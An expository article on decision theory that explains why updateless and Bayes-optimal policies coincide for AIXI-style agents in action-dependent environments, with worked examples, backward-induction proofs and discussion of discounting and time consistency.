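# Why updateless and Bayes-optimal policies coincide for AIXI-style agents, and when predictors or copies separate them

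## What do "updateless" and "Bayes-optimal" mean for an agent like AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It starts with no knowledge of its world except that some computer program could generate it, and it chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built the model by combining sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which provides probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can fully carry out AIXI's calculation, so the model serves as a limit case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

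Updateless decision theory developed separately, from puzzles about agents that others can copy or predict. Wei Dai proposed it on the forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In the theory as it stood by 2010, an agent judges a whole plan of behaviour by the beliefs it held before observing anything, then carries out the part that fits what it observes. AIXI seems to do the opposite, since Genewein and colleagues describe it as revising its beliefs after every observation and planning from the revised ones.

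### The loop of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. In Hutter's chess example, each step is one move, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it has won. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$.

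A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The word "possible" matters here, because a policy also covers histories that never come about: a complete chess policy contains a reply to blunders that no opponent will ever make. (Some policies give probabilities over actions instead of a single action.)

An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of the next percept, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, from the history and the latest action. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

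$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \nu(e_i \mid h_{<i} a_i).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs from outside. The environment has a probability for each percept once somebody supplies the actions, and no opinion about which actions will come. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a complete history, when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\nu$, as a product of two factors:

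$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t}) \cdot \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Everything about the agent sits in the factor $\pi$, and everything about the world sits in the factor $\nu$.

The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ of a policy in an environment is the expected total of its rewards, $r_1 + \dots + r_m$, over a lifetime of $m$ steps. Hutter keeps $m$ and the sets of actions and percepts finite to guarantee that a best policy exists. Kim and Lee let the agent live forever and discount later rewards. A finite lifetime is enough for the definitions here. The value from some history onwards, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$, counts only the rewards still to come.

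### What AIXI believes and how it chooses

An agent that knew $\nu$ would only have to search for the policy with the highest value. AIXI does not know $\nu$. It holds a weighted average over candidates instead:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and the sum runs over all computable environments (strictly, all lower semicomputable ones, whose probabilities a program can approach from below). The average $\xi$ is called the universal mixture. Hutter gives an environment that takes a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The exact weights depend on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in $\xi$ can add up to less than one. Such an assignment is called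 a semimeasure, and the missing probability represents the chance that percepts stop.

As percepts come in, Bayes' rule shifts the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

Environments that gave high probability to what happened gain weight, and the others lose it. If the candidates are deterministic programs, as in Hutter's version, any program that would have produced a different percept is eliminated, and the rest keep their relative weights. The agent's own policy doesn't appear in the formula because it would contribute the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, and cancel.

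AIXI then chooses by a procedure known as expectimax:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t} \,\|\, a_{t:m}).$$

Each $\max$ picks the best action, and each sum averages over the percepts that might follow. They alternate from left to right, in the order the actions and percepts would occur. The last factor is the probability the mixture assigns to the remaining percepts, given the history so far.

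A toy case shows the order of operations. Suppose an agent can press a button twice. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.4. The risky button always gives 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world, and the agent's prior gives the good world a weight of 0.3. For a single press, the risky button has the lower expected reward, 0.3 against 0.4. With two presses, it is the better first choice. With probability 0.3, the agent gets 1, learns that it is in the good world and presses the risky button again for another 1. With probability 0.7, it gets nothing, learns that it is in the bad world and switches to the safe button for 0.4. The expected total is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. If the agent starts with the safe button, it learns nothing from that press and its expected total is at most 0.8.

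If the agent had to fix both presses beforehand, without using what the first one revealed, its best plan would be to press safe twice, for 0.8. Letting the second press depend on the first percept adds 0.08, and expectimax allows this because the second $\max$ is inside the first sum. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI in general needs no separate bonus for exploration, because an informative action is already valued for the reward that the information will bring.

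The same authors are careful about the sense in which AIXI is optimal. It does not collect the most reward in every environment, and in the bad world of the toy case the agent would have done better never to touch the risky button. No other agent, though, has a higher expected reward when one averages over all the environments with the prior weights. That is what "Bayes-optimal" means: a Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises

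$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Kim and Lee define AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture $\xi$, so it is Bayes-optimal by definition. Hutter hoped for a stronger, universal optimality that would not depend on the prior. A convergence result supports that hope. If the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities along the history the agent experiences. But Hutter adds that good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent can predict accurately along the path it takes and still be wrong about a path it never tries.

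### Two machines with private tapes

Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite program that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The two machines share two tapes, one carrying actions from the agent to the environment and one carrying percepts back. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Hutter also stipulates that the machines do their own working on "mutually inaccessible work tapes".

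Under this stipulation, an environment can respond only to the agent's actions, not to its program, its unfinished calculations or what it would do in other circumstances. If two policies choose the same actions along one course of events and differ everywhere else, an environment in Hutter's model has to treat them identically for as long as that course of events lasts, because it receives the same symbols from both. If the agent picks an action by tossing a coin, the environment can respond to the result of the toss but not to the odds.

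The notation has the same restriction. In $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, the probability of a percept depends on the history and the latest action but not separately on the policy $\pi$, so the environment is called action-dependent. A policy-dependent environment would need a further argument, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t, \pi)$. For example, a card table that pays according to the card a player puts down is action-dependent. If it instead pays according to the card the player would have put down from a different hand, it is policy-dependent, and Hutter's tape model cannot describe it directly.

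None of this limits how clever the environment can be. Hutter remarks that it can learn from the agent just as the agent learns from it, since it can interpret the agent's outputs in any way, but it must learn from those outputs alone. AIXI's candidate worlds also leave out AIXI itself. The mixture includes only computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, the agent cannot consider itself part of the world it is reasoning about.

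### Where updateless decision theory came from

Dai's starting point has no such wall between agent and world. *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the position of a decision algorithm, $S$, that has access to its own source code. The algorithm receives an input $X$, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output $Y$. What follows if $S$ returns this output on this input, and not some other? Most directly, every program that runs $S$ as a subroutine on input $X$ receives $Y$ at that point. So does any program that runs a different subroutine logically equivalent to $S$. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. An agent that is unsure which universe it inhabits has a whole list of them to care about, $P_1, P_2, \dots$

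To choose, the algorithm goes through the possible outputs one at a time. For each it consults what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", an unspecified component that assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run if $S$ gave that output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the rule into a formula:

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E).$$

$E$ is a joint record of how all the programs run, $M$ is the probability from the mathematical intuition, and $U$ is the utility. The algorithm returns the $Y$ with the highest score.

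Dai deliberately left Bayes' rule out of this procedure. When input $X$ arrives, the algorithm does not eliminate the programs in which $X$ never occurs and rescale the rest. It can safely ignore such a program if what $S$ does on $X$ has no effect there. But if something in the program depends on how $S$ would respond to $X$, the program still counts in the decision. This is why the theory recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, the predictor puzzle Dai uses as a first example.

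Another example in the 2009 post has no predictor. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an algorithm states its probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. Dai writes the urn as a short program with a number that fixes the order of the balls, and asks which outputs of $S$ would give the best average score over all 10! (about 3.6 million) values of that number. The best output is the fraction of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, and so on. A Bayesian would reach the same numbers by updating on each draw. Dai's algorithm gets them without updating, by choosing the output for each sequence of draws that does best on average. Dai comments that the theory can reproduce Bayesian reasoning "when the situation calls for it".

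The 2009 rule chose an output only for the input that had actually arrived, so it had to guess what the same algorithm would do with other inputs. Dai fixed this flaw in February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case in which the flaw matters. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of \$10 or \$20, but also simulates the answer the agent would have given had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent thinks there is less than a one in three chance that it would say "\$20" on the other side, it does best to say "\$10" on this one. It can therefore end up with \$10 whichever way the coin lands, although nothing prevents it from taking \$20.

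The repair is to choose all the answers at once. In McAllister's notation the agent now scores complete mappings $f$ from inputs to outputs,

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E),$$

finds the best mapping $f^*$ before looking at its input, and then returns $f^*(X)$. With the coin there are four mappings to compare, and "\$20 on either side" wins. Dai named the new version UDT1.1. Since an input holds everything the agent remembers and perceives, a mapping from inputs to outputs is very nearly what Hutter's framework means by a policy.

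The two theories very nearly match, but they differ in how much they specify. AIXI's $\xi$ fixes the probability of every percept after every action. UDT's function $M$ must give probabilities for what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it may never give, and there is no agreed account of how to compute them. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists this among several open problems and doubts whether the theory is even on the right track. We can set this problem aside when comparing UDT with AIXI, because AIXI can borrow the ranking principle and use $\xi$ in place of $M$.

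### Ranking policies and ranking actions

Updateless evaluation in this sense ranks whole policies by their expected utility under the prior, before any observation. For AIXI's mixture, it scores each policy once, by $V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ with the original weights $w(\nu)$. After a history $h_{<t}$, the agent does what the highest-scoring policy prescribes for that history.

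In updating evaluation, the agent first observes the history $h_{<t}$, then replaces the prior weights $w(\nu)$ with the posterior weights $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ and ranks only its remaining options by future rewards. LessWrong makes the same distinction, saying that updateless decision theory picks the best policy according to prior beliefs, while its better-known rivals pick the best action according to posterior beliefs.

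An agent is dynamically consistent if it never wants to depart from the plan it previously judged best. It lacks this property if its later rankings can overturn its earlier ones. People lack it when, for example, they plan in the evening to get up early but no longer want to when the alarm rings. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who values \$100 in a week and \$200 in two weeks equally will much prefer to wait for the \$200 if both dates are a year later. An agent with such preferences has a reason to bind itself in advance, or to rewrite its own program while it still agrees with its plan, and LessWrong describes this as a safety problem for artificial agents.

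AIXI should be updateless by definition, because a Bayes-optimal policy is the one that scores highest under the prior, yet its procedure updates at every step. In the two-button example, suppose the agent has pressed the risky button and received nothing. Its posterior now gives the good world zero weight, so an updating agent drops that world's rewards from its calculation. The updateless score of its policy still includes them, and they account for 0.6 of the 0.88, even though the agent now knows it is not in that branch. The question is whether the dropped terms can ever change which action scores highest, given that AIXI's environments respond only to its actions. If they can do so in other settings, we also need to know what an environment must be able to read before they matter.

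## Why does choosing a policy in advance give the same actions as updating at every step?

In an action-dependent environment, the terms that an updating agent drops never change which action scores highest. Suppose, for example, that the two-button agent has pressed the risky button, received nothing and has one press left. A policy that prescribes the safe button here has a prior score of 0.88, of which the good world contributes 0.6. An otherwise identical policy that prescribes the risky button again scores only 0.6, all from the good world. The updateless agent compares 0.88 with 0.6, and the updating agent compares 0.4 with 0. Both choose the safe button, because the good world adds the same 0.6 to both updateless scores and leaving it out cannot reverse their order.

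The same thing happens at every history, however many environments the agent considers, as long as its lifetime is finite and fixed.

### A signal and two actions

Suppose the agent is in one of two environments, A with prior probability 0.6 or B with prior probability 0.4. It sees a signal, red or blue, and then chooses action L or action R. The signal is red with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. L pays 1 in A and nothing in B, while R pays 1 in B and nothing in A. (To fit this into the loop of actions and percepts, let the first action be a "wait" with no alternative, and let the signal be the percept that follows it.)

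The table splits the prior value of each of the four policies into the part earned when the signal is red and the part earned when it is blue.

| Policy | Earned on red | Earned on blue | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L always | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| L after red, R after blue | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| R after red, L after blue | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| R always | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

For instance, the 0.48 is the probability that the environment is A and the signal is red (0.6 × 0.8), times the payment of 1. An agent that chooses in advance picks the second policy.

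An updating agent waits for the signal. Red has probability 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, so after red the posterior probability of A is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. L is then worth 0.8 and R 0.2. After blue, the posterior probability of A is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, so L is worth 0.3 and R 0.7. The agent plays L after red and R after blue, the policy that scored 0.76.

The posterior values are the entries in the table divided by the probability of the signal. Both entries for red are divided by 0.60 and both entries for blue by 0.40, so the larger entry in each column stays larger. The choice after red has no effect on the blue column. The agent can therefore pick the larger entry in each column separately and still get the best row.

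Updating therefore takes much less computation. With ten possible colours instead of two, an agent choosing in advance by brute force would score $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies, while an updating agent would compare only two actions for the colour it saw.

### Splitting a policy's value at one history

For the general case, write $R(h_{1:m}) = r_1 + \dots + r_m$ for the total reward in a complete history. The prior value of a policy is the average of this total over all complete histories:

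$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{h_{1:m}} \xi^{\pi}(h_{1:m})\, R(h_{1:m}).$$

Now pick any shorter history $h = h_{<t}$ that the policy reaches with positive probability. Every complete history either begins with $h$ or misses it, so the sum splits in two:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \underbrace{\sum_{h_{1:m}\ \text{misses}\ h} \xi^{\pi}(h_{1:m})\, R(h_{1:m})}_{\text{value from elsewhere}} \;+\; \underbrace{\xi^{\pi}(h)}_{\text{probability of } h} \cdot \underbrace{\big( R(h) + V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \big)}_{\text{expected total given } h}.$$

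Here $R(h)$ is the reward the agent has collected by the time it reaches $h$, and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is the expected reward still to come. In the signal example, if $h$ is the red signal and the agent follows the best policy, the three parts are 0.28, 0.60 and 0.8, which give 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Let $\pi'$ be a policy that differs from $\pi$ only at $h$ and the histories that continue it. Both policies get the same value from histories that do not pass through $h$. Along those histories, their action probabilities are identical, and the percept probabilities are also the same because the environment is action-dependent.

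The probability of reaching $h$ is also the same, since it depends only on what the agent and the environment do before $h$. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter builds this into the definition of an environment, which must be "chronological": the probability of the percepts so far does not change with the actions that come later. Finally, $R(h)$ is already fixed by $h$. Only the reward still to come can differ, and subtracting one policy's value from the other's gives

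$$V^{\pi'}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \xi^{\pi}(h)\, \big( V^{\pi'}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \big).$$

On the left is the updateless comparison between the two policies, which uses the prior. The bracket on the right is the comparison an agent makes once it has arrived at $h$. They differ only by a positive factor, the probability of $h$, so they always favour the same policy. (If that probability is zero, the left side is zero too and the prior has no preference, a gap that belongs with the other assumptions of the proof.)

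The argument would fail if something in the environment could read what the agent would do at $h$ and adjust other percepts accordingly. The value from other histories, or the probability of reaching $h$, could then depend on the agent's choice at $h$.

### The agent's own actions are not evidence

One step is still missing. The bracket contains $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, and this has to be the value that an updating agent computes from its posterior weights. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, shows that a policy's value in a mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments. From $h$ onwards, the weight of each environment has to include how probable it made $h$:

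$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} \frac{w(\nu)\, \nu^{\pi}(h)}{\xi^{\pi}(h)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule with the policy written in. To see the policy disappear, let $\pi(h)$ stand for the probability that the policy chooses the actions in $h$ when it receives the percepts in $h$. Then

$$\frac{w(\nu)\, \nu^{\pi}(h)}{\xi^{\pi}(h)} = \frac{w(\nu)\; \pi(h)\; \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\; \pi(h)\; \nu'(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})} = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})} = w(\nu \mid h).$$

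This is the earlier formula for the posterior weights, with the cancellation written out. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states the same result, provided that the policy gives every action in the history a nonzero probability, because otherwise the fraction would be zero divided by zero.

Suppose the two-button agent tosses a heavily biased coin and presses the risky button only one time in a hundred. Pressing it is equally improbable in the good world and the bad one, so the agent learns nothing about which world it is in until it sees the reward.

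Everything the agent is uncertain about was settled before it acted. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, makes this precise for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), environments in which the agent's actions affect a hidden state that it observes only partially. The initial state does not depend on the policy, so the agent can work out its posterior over initial states from the environment alone. Armstrong also proves that, for any finite number of turns, we can replace such an environment with one in which the initial state is random and everything after it is deterministic. Neither a single agent nor several agents that shared the environment and compared notes could tell the two environments apart.

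In the signal example, the replacement has four initial states: A with red (0.48), A with blue (0.12), B with red (0.12) and B with blue (0.28). The draw happens once, at the start, and the agent learns about the result over its lifetime.

The result would be different for an agent that treated its own choices as evidence about the world. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied agents whose actions and percepts may both depend on a hidden state. In one of their examples, the hidden state is whether the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent may come across a kitten, which would be pleasant to pet, but infected agents are more likely to pet kittens. Beforehand, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

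If the agent treats its whole future policy as evidence, it takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it has no such reassurance beforehand and goes to the doctor. The two methods therefore lead to different decisions, even though the example contains no predictor.

The disagreement goes away when the agent treats its choices as interventions, meaning that it sets the action from outside and ignores whatever would normally have caused it. Everitt and colleagues prove that fixing the entire future policy then gives the next percept the same probability as fixing the next action alone. This holds because the probabilities of later percepts add up to one whatever the later actions are, so they drop out of the calculation. The result is only part of the argument for AIXI, because it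 starts from a given history and does not compare plans made before and after an observation. The intervening agent in that paper also still treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state, whereas AIXI treats both past and future actions as inputs.

### From single steps to a whole policy

So far we have compared two policies that differ only from one history onwards. An updating agent makes a new choice at every step, so we still need to show that these choices together form a policy that is optimal from the start. We do this by backward induction, starting with the last action and working back to the first.

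Define the best achievable value $V^{*}_{\xi}$ as zero once the lifetime is over, and before that as

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \big( r_t + V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{1:t}) \big).$$

An agent that has updated on $h_{<t}$ and takes action $a_t$ assigns $e_t$ the probability $\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, which is the average of the environments' predictions under the posterior weights. Writing out the recursion in full gives the expectimax formula. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the policy that takes a maximising action at every history. If several actions tie, a fixed rule picks one; Hutter suggests the first in alphabetical order.

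The claim is that $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \le V^{*}_{\xi}(h) = V^{\pi^{*}}_{\xi}(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$. At the end of the lifetime, all three values are zero. Now suppose that the claim holds for all histories with $t$ completed steps, and go back one step to a history $h_{<t}$. If $\pi$ takes action $a_t$ there, its value is

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \big( r_t + V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{1:t}) \big).$$

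By the assumption, replacing $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{1:t})$ on the right with $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{1:t})$ cannot lower the total. Then replacing $a_t$ with a maximising action cannot lower it either, and the result is $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$. So $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \le V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$. For $\pi^{*}$ neither replacement changes anything, so it attains the bound. Randomising between actions does not help, because an average is never higher than the largest value in it.

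After $m$ such steps back, the argument reaches the empty history, where the inequality becomes $V^{\pi}_{\xi} \le V^{\pi^{*}}_{\xi}$. So no policy has a higher prior value than the one the agent builds by choosing each action using posterior values. In the signal example, the recursion gives values of 0.8 after red and 0.7 after blue, so the value at the start is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.76.

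The converse follows from the formula for the difference between two policies. Suppose an agent has chosen the policy with the highest prior value and, at some history $h$ it had a positive chance of reaching, finds another continuation with a higher posterior value. Including that continuation in the policy from the start would have raised the prior value by the probability of $h$ times the improvement. But the policy already had the highest prior value, so no such continuation exists. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from its policy at any history it had a positive chance of reaching.

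The literature on AIXI defines the optimal policy in both ways. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls a policy optimal if it attains the highest value at every history, and also describes it as the policy with the highest value at the empty history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the Bayes-optimal policy using the mixture, then notes that this policy maximises expected reward under the posterior after any history.

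### Hutter's two forms of the agent

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter reaches the equivalence in two steps, starting with an agent that knows the true probabilities. The probabilities form a distribution $\mu$ over deterministic environments, each a function $q$ from actions to percepts. By definition, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected total reward over its lifetime, so it chooses its policy once, in advance.

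Hutter then describes an agent that replans. In each cycle, it updates on the percepts so far, searches for the policy with the highest expected reward from there on, and uses that policy for a single action. Hutter joins these actions into one policy and states that, if the lifetime $m$ is constant, it "coincides with" the policy chosen at the start. The lifetime must be constant because an agent whose horizon moves forward over time may change its plan between cycles.

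The second step, Theorem 5 in the paper, leads from the replanning agent to expectimax. Hutter calls the version that searches through whole policies and whole environments the functional form, and the version with alternating maxima and sums the explicit form. The theorem states that they produce the same actions if the probabilities in the explicit form come from the environments in the functional one:

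$$\mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\; q(a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}} \mu(q).$$

The probability of some percepts given some actions is the total weight of the deterministic environments that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. In the signal example, two of the four deterministic worlds show red, with weights 0.48 and 0.12, so red has probability 0.60. Seeing red eliminates the other two worlds. The weights of the remaining two stay in the ratio four to one, so the posterior for A is 0.8. Hutter keeps both forms because the functional one is more convenient for theory and the explicit one for calculation.

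Hutter leaves the proofs of these two statements to other works, but the splitting argument and the backward induction above cover the finite case. His statements also concern a known $\mu$, whereas AIXI uses the mixture $\xi$. This difference is small because a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) notes. The agent can therefore plan in the mixture as it would in a single known environment. That proposition assumes prior weights that add up to one, and the missing probability in AIXI's semimeasure needs separate treatment.

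### Normal form and extensive form

Statisticians knew this equivalence decades before anyone proposed AIXI or updateless decision theory. *Applied statistical decision theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes two basic modes of analysis for a person who can run an experiment before making a decision. In normal form, the person lists every complete strategy, with a decision for each possible result of the experiment, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. In extensive form, the person draws a tree of decisions and chance events and works back from the last decisions to the root, replacing each decision with its highest expected utility. In the signal example, comparing the four policies in the table is a normal-form analysis, and using posteriors is an extensive-form one.

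In the terms of the previous section, normal form corresponds to updateless evaluation and extensive form to updating evaluation. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer with the result that the two forms are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility. They then ask which other choice rules make the two forms equivalent.

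Their example is a walker who may buy a newspaper for the weather forecast and then decides whether to pack a waterproof. A rule of choice is "subtree perfect" if what it selects after the forecast doesn't depend on the rest of the tree, such as what would have happened without the newspaper. They identify three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for subtree perfection when the walker compares complete strategies. One is mostly technical, and another amounts to the rule ranking all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The third, a form of the independence principle, requires that if two strategies have the same consequences outside some event, those consequences should not affect the choice between them. Expected utility meets this condition because it adds up contributions from separate events, so a shared contribution cancels, as the good world's 0.6 did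 for the two-button agent.

Huntley and Troffaes also assume "act-state independence", which means that the walker's decisions do not affect how likely the states of the world are. They say that the case without it is beyond the scope of their paper. This assumption is the classical counterpart of assuming that the environment cannot read the policy, so the older theorem does not cover predictors.

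The equivalence also requires the agent to maximize expected utility. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) consider an agent that has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. In one of their examples, which comes from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The chance of heads on the second toss is one half beforehand, but after the first toss it could be anything from 0 to 1.

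After seeing the first toss, the agent can take a sure 4 or a ticket that pays 10 if the second toss comes up heads. If it plans ahead, it should take the ticket whatever the first toss shows, because that plan is worth 5 on average under every distribution in the set. A plan that takes the ticket after one result and the 4 after the other could be worth as little as 2 on average. But once the agent has seen the first toss, the ticket's average value could be as low as 0, so the agent takes the 4.

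Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution against the agent, either before the observation or after it. These are two different games, and an agent that updates switches from the first to the second. With a single distribution, the bookie has no choice to make, so the games are the same and the inconsistency "cannot arise". AIXI avoids the inconsistency because it averages its many environments into one mixture distribution.

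Conversely, Bayes' rule can be derived from consistency between earlier and later choices. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) require only that an agent minimises its expected loss when it first predicts a sequence, and that it keeps its prediction when the next symbol agrees with it. For this to hold for every possible loss function, the sequences that remain possible must keep their relative weights, which is Bayesian conditioning. They extend the argument to AIXI by replacing sequences with environments. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites a similar theorem by Ghirardato (2002), in which dynamic consistency and axioms about conditional choice together imply Bayes' rule.

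The requirement has to cover every loss function because an agent with a wrong posterior can still choose the planned action under some payoffs. Suppose that after red the agent in the signal example assigned A a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8. It would still play L, as planned. But suppose R paid 3 in B instead of 1. The best plan would still play L after red, because L would add 0.48 to the plan's expected payoff and R would add 0.36. After seeing red, though, the agent would expect 0.7 from L and 0.9 from R, so it would abandon the plan and play R.

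## What else does the equivalence assume?

The proof that advance and step-by-step choices coincide also assumes that the agent weighs the rewards after a history $h$ the same way at the start of its life as it does once it reaches $h$. Discounting can break this assumption, and so can the missing probability in AIXI's prior. The agent can then abandon its own best plan even if nothing in its environment predicts it.

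### Discounting that moves with the agent

An agent that discounts multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on when the reward arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let these weights change as the agent ages. At step $k$, the agent gives weight $d^k_t$ to a reward arriving at step $t$. It finds the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_{t \ge k} d^k_t\, r_t$, takes one action, and then plans again with the next set of weights.

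In one of their examples, the agent moves right or up at each step. Moving right gives no reward. The first move up gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$, and no later move gives any reward, so the agent earns 1/2 if it first moves up at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 or 3/4 at step 3. It has a two-step horizon, so it counts the rewards at the current and next steps in full and ignores the rest.

At step 1, the best policy under these weights is to move right and then up, which earns 2/3. At step 2, the reward available at step 3 falls within the agent's horizon, so the agent now prefers to move right again and then up, for 3/4. It makes the same choice at every later step, always planning to move up next, and never earns anything. It would have earned 2/3 if it had followed the policy it chose at step 1. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth also have this kind of horizon. Lattimore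 and Hutter presume that these programs seldom have this problem because most games do not have rewards structured this way.

The same paper proves which weights are safe. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each step $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

At each later step, the agent's weights on the remaining steps must be a rescaling of the weights it first gave them. The two-step horizon violates this condition. At step 1 the agent gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1.

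Rescaling the weights doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number. To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a choice between a reward at one step and another at a later step, sized so that the agent is indifferent under its step-1 weights. If the ratio between the weights on those two steps were different at step $k$, a slight change to one of the rewards would make the agent prefer one option at step 1 and the other at step $k$.

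Most models use what Lattimore and Hutter call sliding discounting, in which a weight depends only on the delay, $t-k$. One step later, every delay is shorter by one, so the theorem requires a constant ratio between the weights for successive delays. Only geometric discounting, with weights $\gamma^{t-k}$, satisfies this, as the economist Robert Strotz found in 1955. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in the example above plans at the outset to move up at step 3, and does so.

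An agent that measures time from the start of its life has more freedom, because it can pick any weights at step 1 and keep them. Hutter's fixed lifetime is one example, with a weight of 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards. Even hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience with weights such as $1/(1+\text{delay})$, becomes consistent when delay is measured from a fixed start, as it is in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026). Delaying a reward from step 1 to step 2 then halves its weight, while delaying it from step 10 to step 11 multiplies its weight by 10/11. The best policy must therefore take into account how many steps have passed. AIXI's policies can always do this, because they depend on the history, and its length gives the number of steps.

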